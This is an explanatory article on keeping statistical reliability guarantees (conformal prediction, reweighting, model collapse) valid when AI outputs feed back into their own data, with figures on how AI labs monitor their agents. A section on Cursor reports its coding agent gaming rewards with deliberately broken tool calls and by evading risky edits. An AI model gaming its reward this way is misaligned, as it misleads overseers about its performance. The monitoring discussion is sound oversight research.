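# Reliable AI with less human checking: statistical guarantees that survive feedback between model and data

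## Checking AI systems less, and what a statistical guarantee offers instead

Organisations that use AI systems usually rely on people to catch the systems' mistakes. A human check is a person's judgment of one output or action of an AI system, before or after it takes effect. These checks take time, and AI systems now produce more work than people can read. Statisticians and computer scientists have built methods that use a limited number of human checks to bound how often the system errs in the cases nobody checks.

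A bound of this kind is valid if it holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. Most of the methods assume, in some form, that the cases a developer tests on resemble the cases the system handles later. That is reasonable for a program that sorts letters by postcode, but much less so for a system that acts on the world, picks the data it learns from or helps to build its own successor. The outputs of such a system can alter the data that developers later use to train, calibrate or test it. This effect is called feedback, and the hard part is keeping a guarantee valid despite it.

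### Five arrangements of human checking

"Less human checking" can mean several things, and they go wrong in different ways.

In the fullest form of human checking, a person approves every action, as Google does with its code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (2026), AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then reviewed it. This gives someone a chance to catch every error, though they may still miss some.

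Escalation means passing a case from the AI system to a human, who makes the final decision. Humans don't see the other cases, so they can't correct a mistake if the filter classifies the case as routine and doesn't escalate it.

Suppose an auditor reads 200 outputs chosen at random from 10,000 and finds six wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, or about 300 errors in the whole batch, of which the auditor has caught six. Random audits are a good way to measure how many errors there are, including errors that nobody would have thought to look for, but a poor way to stop particular ones.

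With an alarm, people do no routine checking. Software tracks a running statistic, such as the rate of failed tests or customer complaints, and alerts a person when the statistic crosses a limit. Harm can build up after the system goes wrong and before the alarm sounds.

In the arrangement with the least human checking, a person approves only the rules by which a system updates itself. For example, the person might let a new version replace the current one if it does better on a fixed test, without reviewing any of the individual updates. A flaw in that test can let through any number of bad updates.

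Real deployments combine these approaches. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives figures on how the company oversees its own AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out many steps by themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises the figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before execution and blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 actions in a month. A second monitor checks what the agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, after which about 50 a week reach a human.

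That is escalation through layers of software. At an hour per case, one person could review the fifty transcripts in little more than a working week. The counts depend on how strictly Anthropic has set its filters, and they don't measure how many harmful transcripts both monitors missed. To estimate that number, someone would have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

### How much people still check in 2026

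The most detailed figures come from software development at AI companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. According to a Russian news account of the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, and the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that staff delegate entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It also reports that a human still checks every change before release. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* (2026) describes the 11.9% as changes with very little human involvement and says the other 88% or so needed human steering or a direct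 human contribution.

At DeepMind, agents write most of the code, but people steer or contribute to nearly nine in ten changes and check every change. The share of code that AI writes therefore doesn't measure how much code goes unread.

Researchers at OpenAI each have more agent work to check than before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its coding agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), another Russian news account, adds that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours, up from 0.5 workdays. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran sixteen or more. By OpenAI's estimate, unsupervised agents still fail at more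 than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so checking their work remains valuable even though people have less time for it.

Anthropic uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI to grade its research work from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

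DeepMind counts code changes, OpenAI counts tasks, and Anthropic counts shares of research work, so their figures can't be combined into one measure of how much people check. In all three sets of figures, people still steer or supervise most of the work, and each person has far more of it to supervise than at the start of the year.

### Why checking shrinks

The most obvious reason to check AI systems less is the volume of their output. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they have no more time to read code than before, they can give each line only an eighth as much time on average. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck in software. The same problem is appearing in science, where Google DeepMind's *Conjecture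 Machines* (2026) names how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

Human checking also adds delay and cost. An agent that has to wait for approval before each step loses much of its appeal. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat supervision as an economic choice between a reliable but expensive human controller and a cheap, less reliable AI one, with a further cost for each handover. In their simulations, keeping a human in control throughout gave the best final quality and the highest operating cost, while keeping the AI in control throughout gave the lowest quality and cost. The policy their method learned fell in between.

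Fatigue also weakens checking, because people may check just as often but less carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue": users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users are also trying to get a job done, and must judge each step while keeping track of a plan, the tools the agent has called and a long stream of text that arrives faster than anyone can read it. The paper connects this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is for the rare moment when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

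They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a running plan. The distinction is fair, but theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts of their boredom. It therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size. How well reviewers perform is a separate empirical question.

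Their remedies include forced breaks, rotation between tasks, batches of related actions instead of single prompts, and canaries, which are known errors planted in the agent's output to test whether the reviewer notices them. A reviewer who misses three of twenty canaries has an estimated miss rate of 15%. That estimate applies to real errors only if they are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. The statistical methods rely on the same kind of assumption, stated more precisely.

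### Split conformal prediction

A statistical guarantee starts with a set of cases that people check once. These calibration data are labelled cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses to set a threshold or estimate an error rate. A person, or some slow and trusted procedure, has supplied the right answer for each case. The user also chooses a loss, a number for how bad an outcome is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk is the expected loss, which with this simplest loss is the probability of a wrong answer. The risk tolerance, written α, is the largest risk the user will accept.

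Conformal prediction turns any model's outputs into sets of answers that contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, then risk is 1 minus coverage, and a tolerance of α = 0.1 means coverage must be at least 0.9. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) set out the general construction in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* and credit it to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. The following example uses the simplest version, split conformal prediction, with 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1.

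1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and set aside 99 other cases for calibration.
2. Choose a score that is high when an answer looks strange to the model. If the model predicts a number, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the answer. If it predicts a category, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives that category.
3. Compute the score of the true answer in each of the 99 cases.
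4. Sort the scores and take the one in place ⌈(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1)⌉ = 90, counting from the smallest. Call this threshold q.
5. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at most q.

For example, a model might send each bug report to one of three teams, with q equal to 0.82. The set then contains every team that the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. If the probabilities for a report are 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02, the set contains one team, and software could forward the report without asking anyone. If they are 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09, the set contains two teams, and a person might decide between them.

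To see why the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time, let V₁₀₀ be the score of the true answer in the new case. Its value is still unknown, but we don't need it. The set contains the truth exactly when V₁₀₀ is at most q. Suppose for now that no scores are tied, and we rank all hundred from smallest to largest. If V₁₀₀ is at most q, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it ranks between 1 and 90. If V₁₀₀ is larger than q, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, so it ranks 91 or higher. Coverage is therefore the probability that V₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores.

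This step uses exchangeability. Data are exchangeable if shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution; independent draws from one distribution are a special case. Suppose we know the hundred score values but not which case produced which. The values could have arrived in 100! different orders, and under exchangeability all of these are equally probable. Any given value comes last, in the new case's position, in 99! of them. So the chance that the new case produced the smallest score is 99!/100! = 1/100, and the chance is the same for every other place in the ranking. Adding up the first 90 places gives 90/100. Ties can only raise this figure, so the guarantee is "at least 0.9".

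The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the data's distribution. A bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger. If the bug-report model were guessing, most sets would contain all three teams. The argument does require that the 99 cases stayed out of training. A model tends to fit its own training cases unusually well, so their scores would be too small and the threshold too low.

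Prinster and colleagues show that a coverage guarantee can hold without exchangeability, which only makes the calculation easier. For any joint distribution with a density, the probability that a given value came last is the density summed over all orders that put it there, divided by the sum over all orders. The threshold then becomes a quantile weighted by these probabilities, and the guarantee still holds. But someone must know the density, and a hundred cases have about 10¹⁵⁸ orders. Exchangeability makes every term in the sum equal, so the calculation reduces to counting. Without it, the practical question is which weaker assumptions still make the sum feasible to compute.

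To keep the risk at or below α, the user needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled calibration cases, which means nine for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. With fewer, the formula in step 4 requires a score beyond the largest one, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible answer. The guarantee still holds, but the set gives the user no information. The method works well for ordinary errors, because a few hundred human checks at the start bound the risk in a stream of cases that nobody checks. It is poorly suited to rare disasters because a very small tolerance requires too many labels. For example, a tolerance of one in 47,000, the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocks actions, would require at least 46,999 labelled cases.

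### What the average leaves open

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over cases and calibration draws, not for each case or group. Prinster and colleagues describe it as an average "over many repeated experiments". Each experiment involves drawing 99 calibration cases, computing q, drawing one new case and checking whether its set contains the truth. The set will contain the truth in at least 90% of the repetitions.

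A user, however, draws the calibration cases once and then keeps the resulting threshold. If the draws are independent and the scores continuous, the threshold's long-run coverage is random and follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. An unlucky draw of 99 cases can leave the user with 85% coverage for as long as the threshold stays in use, and the user couldn't tell this from the prediction sets alone. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

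The guarantee offers very little for a single case. An ordinary bug report and one in a language the model has hardly seen both get the same nominal 90%, though the real chance of coverage may be 99% for the first and 30% for the second. A separate guarantee for each kind of case is called conditional coverage. The rank argument cannot provide it for a case whose features never recur, because there are no calibration cases of the same kind to rank it against.

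The same averaging can hide poor coverage in subgroups. If 80% of cases are routine and have coverage of 0.975, while the other 20% are hard and have coverage of 0.6, the average is exactly 0.9 and the guarantee holds. But the people behind the hard cases get a wrong set two times in five. Gaps of this size are realistic for AI agents. OpenAI reports that agents succeed on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time when writing code for the inference and serving software that runs finished models. A developer who knows the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately, and the rank argument then works inside each group. Each group needs its own labels, so ten groups with 99 cases each need 990.

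The groups that cause the most trouble are the ones the procedure itself creates. In the bug report example, imagine that half of the reports yield a set with a single team, and software forwards these without human review. Coverage of 0.9 allows the set to miss the right team in 10% of all reports. If every miss falls among the single-team sets, 20% of the reports that no human sees go to the wrong place. The overall guarantee still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of the automated decisions are wrong. It is easy to misread it that way when the goal is to decide what people can stop checking.

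### When the order of the cases matters

All of this assumes exchangeability, and there is reason to doubt that assumption for an agent's work even before anyone retrains a model. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to read a file at the wrong path and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. They also cite experiments in which researchers inserted incorrect earlier steps into a model's context. Accuracy on later steps dropped, except in the tested variants with an explicit reasoning mode. When earlier errors cause later ones, the order of the steps matters, so a shuffled record is no longer as probable as the original.

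Yan and colleagues' own data give weaker support for the same conclusion. They compared statistical models that used the history of earlier incidents with matched models that did not. One dataset held 163 sessions of coding agents, and the other held 950 benchmark runs with 9,017 scored decisions, 270 of them failures. On both datasets, models that used the incident history better predicted later incidents in data not used to fit them. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and their incident labels provisional. The result also does not establish that exchangeability fails. If some sessions are harder than others throughout, past failures will help predict future ones even if the order of the steps is irrelevant.

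A developer can avoid part of the problem by calibrating on whole sessions rather than individual steps. Sessions may well be exchangeable even when the steps inside them are not, and 99 checked sessions would then support a bound on the share of future sessions that go wrong. This stops working once the system influences which sessions or inputs come next. Prinster and colleagues observe that letting a model select its own next data point is enough to shift the distribution of the data, and the shifts can accumulate over rounds.

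## Five ways a model's behaviour changes the data used to judge it

The rank argument behind split conformal prediction compares one new case with 99 calibration cases. The comparison is fair only if the same process produced all 100 cases, each calibration case is labelled with its true answer, and the scoring rule treats the new case the same way as the others. A deployed model's behaviour can undermine any of these conditions.

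*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these effects by the part of a decision system they reach: who turns up, what those people are like, what the system observes about them, what happens to them afterwards, and which data the model retrains on. That suits the study of bias, but for a guarantee it is more useful to sort the effects by which step of the rank argument fails, which gives a different set of five.

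### Feedback and ordinary drift

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Bug reports look different after an operating-system update, whether a person or a model sorts them. Changes that would have happened even if nobody had deployed the model are drift, and the rest are feedback. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts in data, makes the same distinction. It covers only settings where the data don't depend on the model, so it leaves out recommendation systems, dialogue agents and fraud detection.

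The rank argument fails under both drift and feedback, since the arithmetic is the same whatever caused the shift, but the repair depends on the cause. After drift, a developer can label fresh cases and recalibrate without shifting the data again. After feedback, recalibrating changes the model's behaviour, which may shift the data again. Prinster and colleagues use one advantage that feedback has over drift. When the system itself makes the choices that shift the data, the developer can know the rule behind them and calculate how far the data have shifted, which is impossible when the cause is an operating-system update.

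One way to tell drift from feedback is to have people handle a small random share of cases without the model. If those cases change as much as the rest, the cause is drift. This comparison fails when the model also influences the human-handled cases, as happens with generated text on the open web. Terms for the two also overlap: *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) uses "induced concept drift" for a change that the learner causes, which is feedback under the definition above.

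### The system chooses its next inputs

With this kind of feedback, which Prinster and colleagues call feedback covariate shift, the distribution of the next input X depends on earlier data, while the probability of each right answer Y given X stays the same. The shift is one-step if the system picks new inputs once, after calibration, and multistep if every pick can depend on all the earlier ones. Active learning, in which a model requests labels for the examples it would learn most from, is multistep.

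The counting of orders fails because it treats every order as equally likely. If the system selects unusual inputs more often, orders that end in an unusual case become more likely, and the new score is among the ten largest more than 10% of the time. In the earlier example, coverage was 0.975 on routine cases and 0.6 on hard ones. If the system chooses hard inputs half the time instead of a fifth of the time, average coverage drops from 0.9 to 0.79, although the model is no worse on either type. A developer who knows the selection probabilities can correct for this by reweighting the calibration cases.

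A system can shape its inputs without selecting them. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers. When those users stop using the assistants, the remaining recordings come from native speakers, so the measured error rate falls.

### The system determines which cases get a human label

Here the stream of inputs and answers doesn't change, but people label only the cases selected by the model's output. Lenders learn about repayment only from applicants who got a loan, and police record crime mostly where they patrol. The rank argument still works among the labelled cases, but it fails when we treat a new, unreviewed case as the hundredth member of that group.

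Suppose a model handles 800 of every 1,000 cases alone and escalates the 200 on which it is least confident to reviewers, who record whether its proposed answer was right and correct it if not. Then a supplier renames a product, and the model starts misrouting a whole class of reports with high confidence.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 800 automated cases | 32 (4%) | 96 (12%) |
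| Wrong proposals among the 200 reviewed cases | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Wrong answers that take effect | 32 | 96 |

The number of wrong answers that take effect has tripled, but the only measured error rate hasn't changed. The renaming is ordinary drift, while the labelling creates feedback because the model's confidence determines which cases people look at.

The model's overall error rate is 0.8a + 0.2 × 0.3, where a is the error rate among the automated cases. The reviewed labels give no information about a, so the overall rate could be anything from 6% to 86%. Labels from a random audit of the 800 automated cases would narrow that range, but reviewing more of the escalated cases would not.

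The reviewed error rate can even fall, rather than stay flat, as the model gets worse. If the model becomes overconfident on 20 of the 60 reviewed cases it used to get wrong, those 20 skip review. The reviewed error rate falls from 30% to 22% (40 of 180), while 20 more errors take effect. A manager watching that rate would conclude that the model had improved and might cut the review budget.

### The predictions change the outcomes

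Performativity is the effect of deployed predictions on the outcomes they predict. It makes the distribution of Y given X depend on the prediction. Pagan and colleagues describe a lender that charges a higher interest rate to applicants whom its model rates as risky. The higher payments make default more likely. Calibration cases from before the change record what borrowers did at the old rate, so the outcome for a new borrower with the same X follows a different distribution. The new borrower's score is therefore no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores.

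People may also adjust their applications to get a better decision, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls strategic classification. If a padded application looks just like an honest one, the same X goes with a different Y, and the old threshold fails in the same way.

### The same test data choose between versions

The guarantee can fail even when the inputs, labels and outcomes are all sound, if the developer used the calibration cases to pick the model. The rank argument needs a scoring rule chosen without looking at those cases. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions on the same 100 cases, and each has a true error rate of 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best one will show an error rate of about 5% on average. Its scores on those cases are low partly by luck, so its score on a new case will tend to be higher. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical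 Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, point to the same pattern in a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass.

### The outputs become training data

In the last kind of feedback, a later version of the model trains on an earlier version's outputs. This alone doesn't break the rank argument, which works for bad models too. A model ruined by its own outputs would keep its 90% coverage, but with larger prediction sets.

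The guarantee fails when the outputs leak further. If the calibration data treat an earlier model's answers as correct, the scores measure agreement with that model and come out too small. If the training data contain copies or paraphrases of the calibration cases, those cases no longer count as held out. Both leaks are hard to rule out in text collected from the web. A developer must also recompute the threshold for each new version, since the old threshold was computed from the previous version's scores.

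The direct harm is to the model, and researchers have argued for several years about how large it is.

### Model collapse and the first reply

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on encyclopaedia text. They had it write a continuation for every block of that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the cycle. They tested each model on the original test data using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Fine-tuning on real text cut perplexity from 115 to 34, but later generations trained only on generated text did worse than the first fine-tuned model. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

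They named the effect model collapse. The models first lose the rare parts of the original distribution and later converge on a narrow distribution that hardly resembles it. The simplest cause is sampling. A type of sentence with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences. If it is absent, a model that reproduces its training data exactly gives it a probability of zero, and it can never come back. If the cycle runs long enough, only one type remains. This happens even without drift in the true distribution.

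Earlier data usually remains available after a model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested two options, replacing all the data each round and adding the new synthetic data to everything collected before. In language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories, replacement raised the test error each round, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it. Models also got worse, though more slowly, when each round replaced the data with a synthetic set that grew as fast as the accumulated one, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference.

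Their analysis of linear regression explains the difference. Under replacement, each round's estimation noise adds the same amount to the squared error, so the added error after n rounds is proportional to n. Under accumulation, round i's noise enters a pool i times as large, so its contribution is divided by i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6, about 1.64, for any number of rounds. If the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, the contributions shrink only as 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

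Accumulation didn't rescue everything. In an experiment with generated faces, the error still crept up, and details such as glasses disappeared from the images.

### Filtering with a verifier

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it, with a person, a test suite or a stronger model as the verifier. In the arithmetic experiments of *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unfiltered synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, even though it had fifty times as many training examples. The filter didn't have to be very good for the new model to overtake the generator. The crossing point was around 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means a perfect verifier.

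In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study many rounds of retraining on verified synthetic data. In their regression model, the true parameters are θ* and the verifier accepts data that agree with its own estimate, θ_c. They prove that the distance between the trained model and θ_c shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise that disappears as the synthetic sample size grows. The model therefore converges to θ_c. It keeps improving if the verifier is right, but if the verifier is slightly wrong, early gains can stall or reverse, and the model ends up with the verifier's error.

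They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and filtered its output for 40 rounds, using a verifier trained on the full set of 60,000 real digits. The generator's score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, reached 21.17, against 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Much of the improvement came from information about the real digits that the verifier passed on through its yes-or-no decisions. Verifiers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains or none.

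Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital that filters synthetic records by their similarity to its own patients. They prove that, for Gaussian data and a fixed target, this filter drives the variety of the data to zero even if the hospital keeps all its original records. After t rounds, those records make up only one part in t + 1 of the pool. So combining retained real data with filtering doesn't always prevent collapse.

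Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also find that tightening the verifier's threshold can raise the error, even when the verifier has perfect knowledge of the truth. A tighter threshold leaves fewer examples to train on, and it can favour examples that the model already handled well, which teach it little. The error rises when training updates only some of the parameters, a common way to save computing power. When training updates all of them and the threshold is tight enough relative to the randomness in the generated answers, repeated rounds shrink the initial error geometrically.

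### Where the dispute stands

Much of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, two teams disagreed about the same graph, in which a measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

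*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the average over many hypothetical chains of models is the wrong measure, because developers run only one chain. If each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed-size sample from the previous one, using the standard unbiased formula for variance, the variance goes to zero in almost every chain. The average variance across chains still never changes, because a few chains have enormous variance.

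Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error for large models trained on web data, because real data accumulate and filters keep improving. They do expect rare material to disappear, at an unknown rate. Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, writing that even a small share of synthetic data can start a collapse. They add that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible, citing the 2023 preprint of the original experiments. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in the networks of models it analyses, collapse depends on whether a model receives information from an unstable source. A model trained purely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its source is steadily anchored in real data.

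The milder view looks better supported for web-scale pretraining. It is less reassuring for a company that fine-tunes an agent on its own recent logs, since the company may plausibly discard old data. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that with a constant amount of filtered synthetic data per round, performance on its tasks first rose and then fell. A marginal guarantee can also miss the disappearance of rare cases if the average stays stable. Xie and Hu suggest watching for a drop in the number of distinct phrases and for early losses on rare subjects.

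### A coding agent that learns from accepted changes

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' responses to its coding agent Composer into rewards, retrains the model on them and can ship a new version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, March 2026). GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train on interaction data from individual users of its assistant Copilot unless they opted out. The data include suggestions that users "accepted or modified".

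An accepted change becomes part of the code that the agent reads next time, so the agent influences its own input even without retraining. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had 15 coding agents repeatedly extend their own earlier solutions. Complexity became more concentrated in 77% of the runs, and redundant code increased in 75.5%. Calibration on new projects would therefore be a poor guide to the agent's reliability on the tenth extension of an old one.

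Notes that an agent writes for itself are harder to classify. A workable test is to hold the task and the code fixed and check whether the notes change how the agent responds. If they do, they have worked as training data, even though no weights changed. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that stored the lesson to answer "N/A" when no code repository had enough stars. The agent retrieved this lesson in three related tasks and failed all eight attempts at each, although matching repositories existed. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors that only affect later behaviour from errors that the agent also writes into new notes. Only the second kind can persist after the original note is deleted.

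Selective labelling caused two failures at Cursor. The company at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, meaning malformed commands to read a file or run a program. Its model, Composer, learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. It caught the second through monitoring and fixed it by changing the reward.

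The remaining kinds also occur at Cursor. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the codebase, but a developer who would have written something better may keep the agent's version because it is already there, so the agent's proposal changes the outcome. Every new version must also pass Cursor's evaluation suites. A new version every five hours means up to 33 decisions a week, all based on the same tests if the suites stay fixed. Finally, Cursor trains Composer's successor on Composer's outputs, weighted by reward.

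Jackson and colleagues argue, fairly, that cheating is harder to get away with when an agent serves real users than on a simulated benchmark, because people with work to finish complain when the agent fails them. Users therefore act as a kind of verifier, but code with a security flaw that none of them notices earns the same reward as clean code. If the result of Yi and colleagues carries over from regression, such an agent will drift towards whatever users accept.

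## Reweighting old data when the system chooses its next inputs

When a system picks its own inputs, the calibration data contain too few of the kinds of cases it picks most often and too many of the rest. In the earlier example, a fifth of the calibration cases were hard, but the system later chose hard inputs half the time, and coverage fell from 0.9 to 0.79. A developer who knows these two rates can correct for the change without labelling new data, by counting each hard calibration case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each routine one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times when setting the threshold.

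These factors are likelihood ratios, meaning an input's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved that weighting the calibration scores by this ratio restores the coverage guarantee, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. In covariate shift, including the kind caused by feedback, only the distribution of the inputs changes.

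### Weighted conformal prediction

Write w(x) for the likelihood ratio at input x. Ordinary split conformal prediction gives the same share, 1/(n + 1), to each of the n calibration scores and to the unknown score of the new case. The weighted version gives calibration case i the share

w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new case gets w(x) divided by the same sum. Since nobody knows the new score yet, the method places that share at infinity. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α.

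Suppose four calibration cases have scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and weights 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and a new case has weight 2. The five weights sum to 6.

| Score | Weight | Running total, equal shares | Running total, weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.667 |
| ∞ (new case) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For a coverage of 0.6, the threshold is 3 with equal shares and 4 with weighted ones. For a coverage of 0.8, equal shares give a threshold of 4. The weighted shares of the four calibration cases add up to only 0.667, so the weighted threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer.

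The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we know the five cases but not which of them is the new one. If case i is the new one, its input came from the new distribution and the other four came from the old one. This makes the data w(Xᵢ) times as probable as if all five had come from the old distribution. The chance that case i is the new one is therefore w(Xᵢ) divided by the sum of all five ratios, which is its share. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant leaves the shares unchanged, so a developer needs to know w only up to a constant factor.

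Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils (wing sections). They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and built two test sets from the rest. One resembled the calibration data, and the other over-represented certain inputs by a known factor. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, the unweighted method covered 90.2% of the first test set but only 82.2% of the second. With the true weights, coverage on the second rose to 90.8%.

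Coverage also varied more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determined the threshold. The effective sample size is commonly estimated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only that many calibration cases, coverage varied by about the same amount. In the example of routine and hard cases, 99 calibration cases, 20 of them hard, have an effective size of about 63.

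### When the model that picks the input learned from the same data

The proof assumed that the new input is independent of the old cases, which is false when an engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on the measurements and has the model propose the next protein. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) formalised this situation, the one-step form of feedback covariate shift, in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. They assume that the labelled cases are independent draws from one distribution and allow any selection rule that ignores the order of those cases.

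An engineer with plenty of data can keep some cases out of training and use them for calibration. Once training has ended, the selection rule is fixed and the calibration cases are independent of the new input, so the ordinary weights are correct. With only 96 measured proteins, holding any back takes away data the model needs for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using every case for both training and calibration. For each candidate answer y to the new input, it scores each case with a model trained on all the others.

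If measured protein i had been the new one, the model would have trained on the other measured proteins plus the actual new one, and it would have proposed inputs from a different distribution. The ratio used to weight case i must use that distribution, so it depends on both the case and the candidate answer y. In general, this means training a separate model for every combination of case and candidate answer. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression, needs only n + 1 fitted models because its predictions are linear in y.

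Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a library of 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with measured brightness. They trained on 96, 192 or 384 variants and then drew a new one with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). λ sets how strongly the draw favors high predictions, and λ = 0 means uniform sampling. Across 2,000 trials per setting on the blue-fluorescence measurements, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. Maintaining this coverage sometimes required very wide intervals, and at λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training variants, many spanned the whole range of brightness in the library. Ordinary covariate-shift weights, which have no guarantee here, often gave even wider intervals.

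In a second experiment, on the shell protein of a virus that researchers modify for gene therapy, Fannjiang and colleagues had more than eight million labelled sequences and could hold back 10,000 for calibration. Coverage was again very close to 90%. The share of new sequences with an infinite set was near zero up to λ = 4 and passed 17% at λ = 7. They suggest using such results to choose λ, and here they would choose 4 or 5. This may be the most practical use of the method, because a developer can see from the width of the sets that the system has moved too far from its data before anyone measures the new sequences.

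### Many rounds of selection

When an agent chooses a new input after every answer, the shift is multistep. In this setting, Prinster and colleagues assume only that the first n cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the way answers depend on inputs never changes.

Their theorem for arbitrary joint densities covers this setting. With f as the density, the weights described earlier are:

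share of case i = (sum of f over all orders with case i last) / (sum of f over all orders).

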